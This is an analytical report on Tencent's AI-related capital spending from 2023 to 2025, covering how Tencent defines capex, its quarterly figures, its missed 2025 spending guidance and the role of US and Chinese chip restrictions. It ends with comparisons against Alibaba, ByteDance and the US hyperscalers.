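# Tencent's capital spending on AI, 2023 to 2025

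## What Tencent counts as capital spending, and how it tripled in 2024

Tencent is a Chinese internet company founded in Shenzhen in 1998 and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2004. It runs WeChat, a messaging and payments app called Weixin in China, which had 1.385 billion monthly users at the end of 2024. Games, subscriptions and other paid entertainment brought in nearly half of its 2024 revenue of RMB 660.3 billion (about US$92 billion). Financial and business services, including cloud computing, brought in about a third, and advertising just under a fifth.

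In 2024 Tencent more than tripled its capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on assets that last for years. Most of the increase went on computing equipment, mainly for artificial intelligence. In 2025 it spent only slightly more than in 2024 and less than it had planned, which its executives blamed on the supply of chips. Testing that explanation requires knowing what Tencent counts as capex.

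Tencent wants AI chips for several purposes. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), the type most used to build and run AI models. Its advertising system uses large models to choose which ads to show, and similar methods recommend videos and support its games. The company also trains its own family of models, Hunyuan. It needs more chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, in its chatbot Yuanbao and in AI features inside WeChat. It also rents computing power to outside customers through its cloud business. Tencent's *2024 Fourth Quarter and Annual Results Presentation* (2025) lists all of these uses.

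Tencent's need for chips is hard to judge from outside because a GPU can justify its cost without producing any revenue labelled as AI. Advertising revenue grew 20% in 2024, for example, and management partly credited AI targeting and AI-made ads.

### What the figure includes

Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* defines capex as additions to its equipment and buildings, including those under construction, and to its investment properties, intangible assets and land use rights. (The state owns urban land in China, so companies buy the right to use it for a fixed term.) Tencent excludes assets it gains by taking over other businesses. It also excludes long-form video, music, game licences and other content, which is a large omission because it paid RMB 24.0 billion for media content in 2024, a third of what it paid for capex.

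A year later, Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025) defined capex more loosely, as consisting "primarily" of investments in computer equipment and components, followed by other property and "certain" intangible assets. Tencent reported the same total for 2023, RMB 23,893 million, under both definitions, so the comparison showing that spending tripled in 2024 still holds.

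Neither definition mentions leased assets, and Tencent reports its lease payments separately, so computing power that it rents would not count as capex. The salaries of its AI researchers would not count either, because they are operating expenses.

Tencent divides its capital spending into operating capex, which is mainly servers and other computing equipment, and non-operating capex, which is mainly buildings and land. In 2024, operating capex rose 267% to RMB 63.4 billion, and non-operating capex rose 102% to RMB 13.4 billion. Those growth rates imply about RMB 17.3 billion and RMB 6.6 billion for 2023, so operating capex accounts for roughly RMB 46 billion of the RMB 53 billion increase.

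Operating capex covers more than AI chips. It rose 144% in the second quarter of 2024 because Tencent invested in both GPU servers and ordinary CPU servers, according to GuruFocus, an investor site that summarised the results call. Tencent's annual results do not separate the two. It is reasonable to infer from management's comments about its purchases that AI chips took most of the money, but no reported figure confirms this.

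Tencent also records capex at a different time from when it pays. On the company's results call in November 2025, the chief financial officer said it usually has 60 days to pay its server suppliers. Servers that arrive in December would therefore count towards fourth-quarter capex, but the cash would leave in the first quarter of the next year. The two measures were fairly close for 2024 as a whole, at RMB 76.8 billion recorded and RMB 72.1 billion paid. The gap can be proportionally larger in a single quarter. In the second quarter, Tencent recorded RMB 8.7 billion and paid RMB 5.9 billion.

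This spending reduces profit later still, because Tencent spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life as depreciation. Depreciation of property, plant, equipment and investment properties rose only 6% in 2024, to RMB 21.1 billion, so most of the cost of that year's purchases reduces profit in later years.

### The quarterly record

Tencent's filings with the Hong Kong exchange give the following amounts for recorded capex. The percentages follow from the revenue in the same filings.

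| Period | 2023 capex (RMB million) | Share of 2023 revenue | 2024 capex (RMB million) | Share of 2024 revenue | Change in capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4,411 | 2.9% | 14,359 | 9.0% | +226% |
| Second quarter | 3,953 | 2.6% | 8,729 | 5.4% | +121% |
| Third quarter | 8,005 | 5.2% | 17,094 | 10.2% | +114% |
| Fourth quarter | 7,524 | 4.8% | 36,578 | 21.2% | +386% |
| Full year | 23,893 | 3.9% | 76,760 | 11.6% | +221% |

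Tencent's capital spending was only RMB 18.0 billion in 2022, or about 3% of revenue. That share was little higher in 2023, although quarterly spending doubled in the middle of the year. Revenue grew 8% in 2024, so growth in the existing business cannot explain why capital spending tripled.

Land probably accounts for much of the apparent start of the AI build-out in the first quarter of 2024 and the dip that followed. The value of land use rights in Tencent's accounts rose by RMB 6.5 billion in the first quarter, equal to nearly half of its capex for the period. In the second quarter, Tencent reported almost no change in land use rights, and total capex fell to RMB 8.7 billion.

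Operating capex rose more steadily. Tencent's growth rates imply it was about RMB 14.7 billion in the third quarter, which leaves just under RMB 14 billion for the first two quarters together. Spending on computing equipment therefore averaged about RMB 7 billion a quarter in the first half of the year, doubled in the third quarter, and more than doubled again in the fourth, to RMB 34.9 billion.

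### The fourth-quarter purchases

Tencent recorded RMB 36.6 billion of capex in the fourth quarter of 2024, about 50% more than in all of 2023 and nearly half of the total for 2024. Operating capex made up 95% of the quarter's spending. Management said little about what the company bought, except that it had stepped up its GPU purchases from the fourth quarter onward.

When it announced the results in March 2025, Tencent (2025) cited its internal business needs, the training of models and "surging demand for inference" from its users as reasons for the increase. Ma Huateng, the chairman and chief executive, linked the increase to a reorganisation of the AI teams that had begun a few months earlier.

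The surge in demand came too late to explain the fourth-quarter spending. Yuanbao's daily users increased more than twentyfold in February and March 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January and Tencent built DeepSeek's models into Yuanbao and WeChat search. Fortune (2025) described Tencent's move as "playing catch-up". By then the fourth-quarter equipment was already on Tencent's books, so the company must have bought it for needs that it already had or expected.

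Tencent already needed more GPUs for its cloud business. Revenue from AI cloud services roughly doubled in 2024, but management said the company's own growing use of GPUs had limited what it could offer outside clients and had held back cloud revenue as a whole. Tencent's own products came first, and the remaining GPUs went to the customers and uses that management considered most valuable. Management expected cloud growth to pick up as the new GPUs came into service.

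Tencent had an obvious motive to blame its slow cloud growth on a chip shortage, and it published no figures for how it divided its chips. But the timing makes the remark more credible. Management described GPUs as scarce inside the company in March 2025, while it was promising to spend more and before it had any shortfall in spending to explain.

The purchases nearly wiped out the quarter's free cash flow, which Tencent defines as cash from operations less payments for capex, media content and leases:

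| RMB billion | Fourth quarter 2023 | Fourth quarter 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Capex payments | 9.3 | 39.0 |
| Payments for media content | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Payments for leases | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Free cash flow | 34.2 | 4.5 |

Free cash flow fell by RMB 29.7 billion, the same amount by which capex payments rose. The squeeze lasted one quarter. Free cash flow for the whole of 2024 was RMB 155.3 billion, down 7%, and Tencent ended the year with RMB 76.8 billion more in cash and deposits than debt. It also spent about RMB 102 billion on share buybacks, well above its capex. A lack of money evidently did not limit its chip purchases in 2024.

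The RMB 39.0 billion in the table is the cash that Tencent paid in the quarter. It is often mistaken for the quarter's capex, which Tencent recorded as RMB 36.6 billion.

It is a little surprising that Tencent paid more than it recorded, because with 60 days of credit and purchases rising fast, payments should lag behind. They did lag in the first nine months of the year, by about RMB 7 billion, and settling those older bills would explain part of the RMB 39.0 billion. Much of the rest probably went on equipment that arrived early in the quarter, or on orders that Tencent paid for in advance. Its long-term prepayments, deposits and other assets grew from RMB 27.7 billion in June to RMB 42.8 billion in December, which would fit advance payment, but that balance sheet line also covers other things.

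### Estimates of how many chips Tencent bought

Tencent's results give amounts of money but no chip counts. The best-known outside estimate comes from the research firm Omdia. Fortune (2024) reported in December of that year that Omdia estimated Tencent had bought roughly 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, when Hopper was Nvidia's main generation of AI chips. Omdia estimated about the same number for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 224,000 for Meta and 485,000 for Microsoft. Data Center Dynamics, reporting on the same research, gave figures of 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google.

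This evidence suggests that Tencent had less computing power than Meta. Today in the Markets noted that Tencent's 230,000 chips include the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. It also reported that Tencent ordered the chips, while Fortune reported that Tencent purchased them. The difference matters because Tencent's spending peaked at the very end of the year, and some chips on order in December may have arrived in 2025. The low counts for Amazon and Google are also misleading, because both companies use AI chips of their own design as well.

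Omdia based its estimates on companies' published capex, server shipments and supply chain information, according to Longport's *"Big Card Buyer" Microsoft* (2024). The Tencent estimate appeared three months before the company reported its fourth quarter, so Omdia could not have used the published total for that quarter, when Tencent did nearly half of its spending for the year. Its estimate must therefore rely heavily on the shipment and supply chain data, which outsiders cannot check.

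Omdia's figure of 230,000 chips can be checked roughly against Tencent's accounts. Tencent's operating capex for 2024 was about US$8.8 billion, or some US$38,000 per chip. That also has to cover the rest of each server, the networks and all the ordinary CPU servers Tencent bought. Omdia's figure is compatible with this budget, but so are many others, because the check depends on the mix of chips and on prices that Tencent does not report.

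Other researchers estimate chip purchases from Nvidia's revenue. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* uses the company's revenue from China, which was US$6.16 billion (about RMB 43.7 billion) in the first half of 2024, up 42.3% on a year earlier. Tencent's operating capex in those six months was just under RMB 14 billion, so even if all of it had gone to Nvidia, Tencent would have accounted for only about a third of those sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, likewise estimates Nvidia's sales to China from the revenue on chips made for that market, and does not explicitly model smuggled chips.

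Nvidia's reported revenue is more reliable than supply chain information, but it covers all of China and does not identify the buyers. Any figure for Tencent alone still requires an estimate like Omdia's. The 230,000 figure is best read as a rough count of orders, including an unknown share of H20s.

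## The 2025 spending plan and how far Tencent fell short

Tencent announced its 2025 spending plan on 19 March 2025, along with its 2024 results. Martin Lau, the company's president, told reporters that capital spending would rise to the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025). Lau put the 2024 figure at 12% of revenue (more exactly, 11.6%). The plan therefore meant that capital spending would grow roughly in line with revenue or somewhat faster, a much more modest increase than in 2024, when it tripled.

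To convert this guidance into a sum, observers had to choose a percentage and forecast Tencent's revenue, and their estimates differed considerably. Morningstar (2025), an investment research firm, estimated about RMB 90 billion (US$12.5 billion). The Chinese news outlet Jiemian thought the total could pass RMB 100 billion, in *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI* (2025). Fortune used analysts' sales forecasts and wrote only "more than $10 billion", a threshold below the US$10.7 billion Tencent had already spent in 2024.

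Some of these reports contain errors. Morningstar also described a projected increase of 30%, but RMB 90 billion is only 17% more than Tencent spent in 2024, and a 30% increase would have meant almost RMB 100 billion. Jiemian applied the percentage to AI investments, but the guidance covered all capex, including offices and land.

### Spending by quarter

Tencent's filings give the following amounts for recorded capex. The first-quarter figure comes from the *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2025* (2025), the second-quarter figure from Tencent's August interim results (2025), and the rest from the *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). The percentages are calculated using revenue from the same filings.

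| Period | 2025 capex (RMB million) | Share of revenue | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 27,476 | 15.3% | +91% |
| Second quarter | 19,107 | 10.4% | +119% |
| Third quarter | 12,983 | 6.7% | -24% |
| Fourth quarter | 19,632 | 10.1% | -46% |
| Full year | 79,198 | 10.5% | +3.2% |

Tencent was on course to meet its 2025 spending plan at midyear. Capex in the first half was RMB 46.6 billion, twice as much as in the first half of 2024 and equal to 12.8% of revenue. In the second half, capex was only RMB 32.6 billion, 39% less than a year earlier and equal to 8.4% of revenue.

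The third quarter was the weakest. Tencent (2025) divided that quarter's capex as follows in its results presentation:

| RMB billion | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating capex | 14.7 | 17.9 | 12.0 |
| Non-operating capex | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 17.1 | 19.1 | 13.0 |

Compared with a year earlier, operating capex fell 18% and non-operating capex fell 59%. About a third of the total decline came from buildings and land, where construction had pushed up the 2024 figure. The comparison with the second quarter is more useful for judging AI spending, because nearly all of the RMB 6.1 billion drop since then was in operating capex.

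Even after this, Tencent could in theory still have met the plan. If it had spent as much in the fourth quarter of 2025 as it did in the same quarter of 2024, its capex for the year would have been RMB 96.1 billion, or 12.8% of revenue.

Tencent gave up on the plan on 13 November, when its chief financial officer, John Lo, said on the results call that capex for 2025 would be below the guided range but higher than in 2024. Management confirmed this in response to an analyst's question and blamed the availability of AI chips. The financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the same revision in *Tencent conference call* (2025).

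Lo gave no new percentage or amount, but his statement implied a narrow range for fourth-quarter spending. Tencent had recorded RMB 59.6 billion in capital spending by the end of September, so it needed another RMB 17.2 billion to match 2024. To stay below even 11% of the year's eventual revenue, it had to spend less than about RMB 23.1 billion in the fourth quarter. It spent RMB 19.6 billion, which put the full-year total only RMB 2.4 billion above 2024.

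Tencent's quarterly capex figures are a poor guide to when equipment arrived. Between the end of March and the end of September, the book value of its equipment, buildings and construction in progress rose by RMB 45.0 billion, according to its first-quarter filing and the third-quarter results from Tencent (2025). Depreciation reduced that value by RMB 13.4 billion over the same period, so Tencent must have added roughly RMB 58 billion of assets, although it recorded only RMB 32.1 billion of capex.

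Long-term prepayments, deposits and other assets fell by RMB 25.4 billion in those six months, which is close to the difference. The most likely explanation is that Tencent counts advance payments for equipment as capex when it makes them, and that much of the equipment it had paid for by March arrived in the spring and summer. If so, the low capex of the third quarter reflects a drop in new purchases more than a drop in deliveries. The balance sheet line also covers other items, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

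### The size of the shortfall

Tencent's revenue for 2025 was RMB 751.8 billion. The table shows what capital spending would have been under four readings of "low teens" as a percentage of that revenue, and compares each result with the RMB 79.2 billion that Tencent recorded.

| Reading of "low teens" | Implied capex (RMB billion) | Implied growth from 2024 | Shortfall (RMB billion) | Shortfall as a share of implied capex |
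|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 82.7 | 8% | 3.5 | 4% |
| 12% | 90.2 | 18% | 11.0 | 12% |
| 13% | 97.7 | 27% | 18.5 | 19% |
| 14% | 105.2 | 37% | 26.0 | 25% |

Any single figure for the shortfall depends on an assumption about what Lau meant by "low teens", which has no fixed definition. The teens strictly begin at thirteen, but people often use the phrase for anything a little above 10%. The shortfall is over seven times larger if he meant 14% than if he meant 11%.

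The 11% reading is possible but a bit strained, because Lau had just given the 2024 share as 12% and RTÉ reported that spending would rise to the low teens. At 11%, the share would have fallen even though the amount rose. Keeping the share at its 2024 level of 11.6% would have required RMB 87.4 billion, RMB 8.2 billion more than Tencent spent. A reading of 12% or 13% fits Lau's remarks better and covers most of the range between Morningstar's estimate and Jiemian's. On that reading, Tencent fell short by RMB 11 billion to RMB 19 billion.

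Part of the gap arose because Tencent's revenue was higher than analysts expected, which raised a spending target set as a percentage of revenue. First-quarter revenue was RMB 180.0 billion, against a Bloomberg estimate of RMB 175.7 billion (Fortune, 2025). Third-quarter revenue was 2% above analysts' consensus, according to Investing.com's *Tencent beats expectations with 15% revenue growth, AI investments paying off* (2025).

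This effect was fairly small. Bloomberg's estimate implied revenue growth of about 10% in the first quarter. If revenue had grown by 10% over the whole year, instead of the actual 14%, it would have reached about RMB 726 billion. A 12% target would then have required capex of RMB 87.2 billion instead of RMB 90.2 billion, reducing the RMB 11 billion shortfall by RMB 3 billion. The slower growth would have nearly eliminated the shortfall only if the target is read as 11%, because Tencent's actual capex of RMB 79.2 billion would have been 10.9% of revenue, less than RMB 1 billion below the target.

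### Cash payments mistaken for capex

Some reports on 2025 give Tencent's capex payments as its capex, a mistake also made about the end of 2024. For example, GMT8 Press' *Tencent Holdings* (2026) gave fourth-quarter capital expenditure as RMB 22.4 billion, which is the cash Tencent paid. Tencent recorded capex of RMB 19.6 billion for the quarter.

The Standard (2025), a Hong Kong newspaper, similarly wrote that Tencent spent RMB 23.0 billion in the first quarter and RMB 22.9 billion in the second. These figures are also cash payments, which were almost flat while recorded capex fell by 30%.

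Mistaking payments for capex is more serious for the year as a whole. Tencent's plan referred to recorded capex. When Lo revised the guidance in November, he compared it with growth of 221% in 2024, which is the growth rate of recorded capex. Tencent's payments over the four quarters total RMB 88.3 billion, up 22% from 2024 and equal to 11.7% of revenue. A reader who took that total for capex could easily conclude that Tencent had roughly kept to its plan.

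Tencent paid RMB 9.1 billion more in capex in 2025 than it recorded. In 2024 it had recorded RMB 4.7 billion more than it paid, so settling the unpaid 2024 amount could explain about half of the 2025 difference.

### What investors could learn from the guidance

Lau's statement gave investors the direction and rough scale of spending, and correctly ruled out both a return to the low spending of 2023 and another tripling. Investors could also use it to estimate how much cash would be left for shareholders and how fast depreciation would rise. Capex barely grew in 2025, but depreciation of equipment and buildings rose 26%, to RMB 26.6 billion, because the equipment Tencent bought in late 2024 and early 2025 had come into use.

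The guidance was an annual percentage of revenue, so it did not specify how spending would be spread across the year. The quarterly share ranged from 7% to 15%. The guidance also did not separate chips from ordinary servers, or computing equipment from land, so Tencent could have met the target by buying an expensive site without adding any computing power.

It also left out AI spending that Tencent treats as an operating cost. Costs and expenses for new AI products, including Hunyuan and Yuanbao, came to RMB 18 billion in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* (2026). Adding this to capex would probably count some equipment twice, because the costs of running AI products normally include depreciation on the servers they use. But a company's AI spending can rise while its capex is flat, and Tencent's research and development costs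 did rise in 2025.

Shareholders had reason to care whether Tencent kept to the plan, because Morningstar described the higher capex as funded by a cut of about 30% in share buybacks. Tencent made that cut, spending about RMB 73 billion on buybacks in 2025, RMB 29 billion less than in 2024, but its capex payments rose by only RMB 16 billion. Its cash and deposits exceeded its debt by RMB 107.1 billion at the end of the year, up from RMB 76.8 billion, so it still had ample money for the equipment it had planned to buy.

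## Was chip supply the reason?

Tencent gave its fullest explanation for the shortfall on its results call in November 2025. Alex Yao, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked whether the lower capex reflected a change in the availability of AI chips, in Tencent's AI strategy, or in how many tokens it expected to process. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and their number measures demand for inference.) Management said that neither its strategy nor its expectations had changed, and that the cause was "indeed a change in terms of the AI chip availability". Tencent's transcript attributes this answer to James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, but it mislabels several speakers, and the answer may have come from Lau, the president.

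Other remarks on the call were consistent with this. Lo, the chief financial officer, attributed the fall in third-quarter operating capex mainly to supply chain changes. In the business review, Mitchell said that revenue from business services, which include cloud computing, had grown despite constraints on sourcing GPUs. Lau repeated the explanation in March 2026, telling reporters that constraints on acquiring advanced AI chips had kept 2025 capex below internal expectations (Reuters, 2026).

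A chip shortage is easier to admit to shareholders than weak demand or a lack of ambition, so Tencent's explanation needs some support from outside the company, which the sequence of events provides.

### Chip rules and Tencent's stocks in 2025

When Tencent announced its spending plan in March 2025, it could still buy Nvidia's H20 without special permission. The H20 was the main Nvidia AI chip legally available to Chinese companies. In April the US government began to require a licence to export it to China, according to Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*.

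Tencent could not easily avoid the rule by buying abroad. A licence requirement from November 2023 also covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

Lau discussed the H20 restriction on the results call of 14 May, saying Tencent had "a pretty strong stockpile" of chips (Tencent, *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). He thought its high-end chips would last for a few more generations of model training, partly because developers had found that smaller clusters could give very good results. Nikkei Asia reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s before the restriction.

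He expected inference to need more new chips than training, especially as reasoning models and AI agents use many more tokens per request. Tencent would try to meet that need with more efficient software, smaller models and other chips it could legally obtain. The US government had just made the last option riskier with guidance, issued on 13 May, that restricted the use of Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world.

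In July, Nvidia said that the US government had promised to license the H20 again. But on its August results call, Tencent still had no definite answer on imports and was waiting for the outcome of talks between the US and Chinese governments (Tencent, 2025). Lau said the company had enough chips for training and many options for inference, and had not revised its capital spending target.

The Chinese government then also became an obstacle. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing had still not settled its policy in December, when it called in the biggest technology companies to discuss whether to let them buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, according to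 The Information (2025).

"Availability" could therefore cover decisions by both governments. Tencent's spending was lowest in the third quarter, when the US was relaxing its position on the H20 and China was hardening its position. Chinese pressure may therefore explain the low point at least as well as US controls do. Reuters mentioned only export restrictions in its account of Lau's remarks in March 2026, but a Chinese company has little reason to draw attention to its own government's part in a shortage.

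The shortage was also specifically of advanced chips, because Tencent was buying Chinese AI chips throughout this period. It is the largest shareholder and end customer of Enflame, a Chinese chip designer, and accounted for about 78% of Enflame's direct sales in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Either Chinese suppliers could not deliver enough chips to fill the gap, or Tencent did not think their chips were good enough.

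### Buildings and early purchases

Part of the shortfall had nothing to do with chips. The quarterly figures that management gave on its results calls, with Dolphin Research's minutes for the fourth quarter, produce the following totals for 2025:

| RMB billion | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating capex | 63.4 | 73.2 | +9.8 |
| Non-operating capex | 13.4 | 6.0 | -7.4 |
| Total | 76.8 | 79.2 | +2.4 |

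Spending on computing equipment rose by about 15%, but spending on buildings and land fell by more than half, which offset most of the increase. If non-operating capex had stayed at its 2024 level, total capex would have been 11.5% of revenue, almost the same share as in 2024. That would have met the plan on the lowest reading of "low teens".

But Tencent must have foreseen most of this decline. The 2024 figure included a large purchase of land use rights in the first quarter of that year. Tencent spent only RMB 1.1 billion on buildings and land in the first quarter of 2025, which was nearly over when Lau announced the plan.

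Another possibility is that Tencent spent less after March 2025 because it had already bought much of what it needed. It recorded RMB 64.1 billion of capex in the six months from October 2024 to March 2025, but only RMB 51.7 billion in the following nine months.

Early buying helps explain why capex barely grew between 2024 and 2025, but not why Tencent missed its target. Management already knew about the fourth-quarter purchases when it set the target, and the first-quarter purchases counted towards it. The stockpile's main effect was probably to help Tencent cope with the shortage.

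### Restraint, and who went without

Tencent's own statements best support the view that it chose to hold back. In May, management said that demand had not yet outgrown the company's GPUs, and Lau preferred improving software to "force buying GPUs". In August, an analyst asked why Tencent was not investing far more in its AI products. Lau replied that it had to spend at "the right tempo" and should not go all in on chips, staff and marketing.

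In November, Tencent's management told a Morgan Stanley analyst that the company had "no insufficiency of GPUs", but shortly afterwards it blamed chip availability. The Information wrote the following month that Tencent had seemed to be taking little part in China's AI race.

Management's two statements in November can both be true because Tencent was still putting its own products before its cloud customers, as it had in 2024. In the answer to Morgan Stanley, management added that it had enough GPUs for internal use but that GPU supply limited cloud revenue. Lau had said in May that advertising and content recommendation came first, because they brought immediate returns, and that model training came next. Renting GPUs to outside customers was a low priority while chips were scarce.

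If Tencent had 100 GPUs, needed 90 for its own products and had cloud customers willing to rent 30, it would have enough for internal use but be 20 short of total demand.

This weakens the supply explanation somewhat. If Tencent's internal needs were met, many of the chips it failed to buy would have gone to cloud customers. In May, management described GPU rental as mostly a reselling business. Tencent could manage without those chips, so it may have been unwilling to pay high prices or accept difficult terms for them.

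However, management said only that it had enough GPUs "at this moment", and companies also buy chips for models and products they have yet to launch. Tencent had been reducing its need for chips to fit its supply, by using smaller models and more efficient software.

Restraint explains the size of the plan better than it explains the failure to meet it. The target was modest from the start, and management's denial in November that its strategy had changed is compatible with a strategy that had always been cautious. Restraint would explain the shortfall only if Tencent had become more cautious after March. Lau's comments about smaller clusters and better software are slight evidence that it did, but he made them a month after the H20 restriction, when the company had to plan for fewer chips.

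### Rented computing power

Tencent may also have rented some of the computing power it could not buy, and this would probably not appear in its capex. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese data centre company. Under US rules, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains.

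Renting could therefore explain part of the shortfall even if Tencent did not use fewer AI chips. How much it explains depends on what Tencent paid for rented capacity in 2025, which its capex figures do not show.

If Tencent rented Nvidia chips in Japan because it could not buy them for use in China, chip supply was still the reason its capex was low, as management said. Renting mainly casts doubt on how much the shortage hurt Tencent.

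### What the 2026 spending adds

Tencent's capital spending rose to RMB 81.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 527% more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected RMB 55.4 billion, according to Eastmoney. Tencent spent RMB 166.2 billion in the first nine months, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

Most of the money appears to have gone to AI. AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* (2026) puts operating capex at RMB 51.8 billion in the second quarter. It lists the uses as the Hunyuan models, AI features in WeChat, cloud services, and inference for WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, Tencent's AI tools for office work and programming.

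Some of the equipment came from Chinese suppliers. Mitchell said in November 2026 that Tencent was continuing to add computing capacity through the Chinese supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Nvidia may have supplied some too, because the US had loosened its licensing policy in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with a case-by-case review. The split between Chinese and foreign chips is not public, so it is unclear which source did more to ease the shortage.

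Tencent's spending grew more than the amount of equipment it bought. Lau said equipment prices were high in 2026 and would stay high in 2027. He gave no figure, but even if prices had doubled, RMB 81.4 billion would have bought about three times as much equipment as Tencent's capex did a year earlier.

Some of that equipment may not have arrived yet, because Tencent was paying for a lot of it in advance. According to AlphaSense, free cash flow in the second quarter was minus RMB 13.8 billion, but would have been RMB 37.6 billion without prepayments for computing power. The prepayments were therefore about RMB 51 billion. *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* (Wei, 2026) reports that large prepayments also reduced free cash flow in the third quarter.

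Capex payments were RMB 59.3 billion in the second quarter and RMB 65.1 billion in the third. Mitchell called both quarters abnormally high and expected prepayments to fall now that Tencent had secured long-term contracts. If Tencent counts advance payments as capex when it makes them, as its 2025 balance sheets suggest, the 2026 figures include payments for equipment it had only reserved.

One would expect spending to surge if a shortage had held Tencent back and then eased. Mitchell's comments also support this reading. He said Chinese chips were processing far more tokens than Tencent had anticipated a year earlier, because inference had become much more efficient. Chips that Tencent had little use for in 2025 could therefore be worth buying in 2026, even without a change in the rules.

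But Tencent also wanted more chips in 2026 than in 2025. Yicai Global's *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says* (2026) reports that Lau said in March the company would more than double its investment in Hunyuan, Yuanbao and other new AI products. Tencent also accepted financial costs that it had avoided in 2025. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that its free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter and its adjusted net profit fell 6% in the third. In the third quarter of 2025, it had generated RMB 58.5 billion of free cash flow.

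Tencent might have found more chips in 2025 if it had been willing to prepay on this scale. The 2026 figures are good evidence that it could have afforded to spend much more, but weaker evidence that it wanted to.

### The restrictions of November 2026

The US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad on 16 November 2026, two days before Tencent reported its third-quarter results (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). TechSpot described the rule as closing the loophole that let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips. A separate provision covers transfers of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US companies (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026).

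The rule came too late to affect the third-quarter figures, but Lau's response suggests that Tencent had come to depend on computing power abroad. Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports him saying that advanced capacity overseas had become scarcer for Chinese companies, whether they rented or built it, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release. It is harder to tell how much Tencent already depended on overseas capacity in 2025.

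Tencent nevertheless expected its capex to stay close to its peak through 2027. Two likely reasons are the long-term contracts it had signed and Lau's view that Chinese suppliers could fully support inference. In May 2025, he had identified inference as the larger source of demand for new chips. The H20 restriction had left Tencent without a ready substitute, but by late 2026 it expected tighter US rules to slow its training without reducing its spending.

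## Tencent beside Alibaba, ByteDance and the US hyperscalers

Alibaba and ByteDance faced the same chip rules as Tencent in 2025, so their spending is a useful check on Tencent's explanation. Alibaba is an online retailer and China's largest cloud provider. ByteDance, a private company, owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's parent) are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale. They needed no licence to buy Nvidia's best chips for use in the United States. Their figures show how much large technology companies wanted to spend, but not how much a Chinese company could have spent.

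The table's figures come from the listed companies' own results and, for ByteDance, from a press report. Renminbi amounts are converted at RMB 7.2 to the dollar in both years.

| Company | 2024 capex (US$ billion) | 2025 capex (US$ billion) | Growth | Share of 2024 revenue | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10.7 | 11.0 | 3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Alibaba | 10.1 | 17.2 | 71% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
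| ByteDance | not published | about 21 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Amazon | 77.7 | 128.3 | 65% | 12.2% | 17.9% |
| Microsoft | 75.6 | 118.0 | 56% | 28.9% | 38.6% |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 74% | 15.0% | 22.7% |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 84% | 23.8% | 35.9% |

Tencent spent slightly more than Alibaba in 2024, but Alibaba spent 56% more than Tencent in 2025. The four US companies' combined spending rose from about $245 billion to $410 billion. Tencent's capex in 2025 was less than 3% of their total.

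Using a single exchange rate keeps currency movements out of the growth figures. Alibaba used a rate of 7.2993 yuan to the dollar in its results for the last quarter of 2024 and 6.9931 a year later. At those rates, Tencent's capex would appear to have grown 8% in dollars, although it grew only 3% in yuan.

### Converting Alibaba's figures to calendar 2025

Alibaba's financial year ends on 31 March, so calendar 2025 covers the last quarter of one financial year and the first three quarters of the next. Its capex for the four quarters comes from its results for January to March, April to June and July to September, and from Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). In millions of yuan:

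24,612 + 38,676 + 31,501 + 28,999 = 123,788

Dividing by 7.2 gives $17.2 billion.

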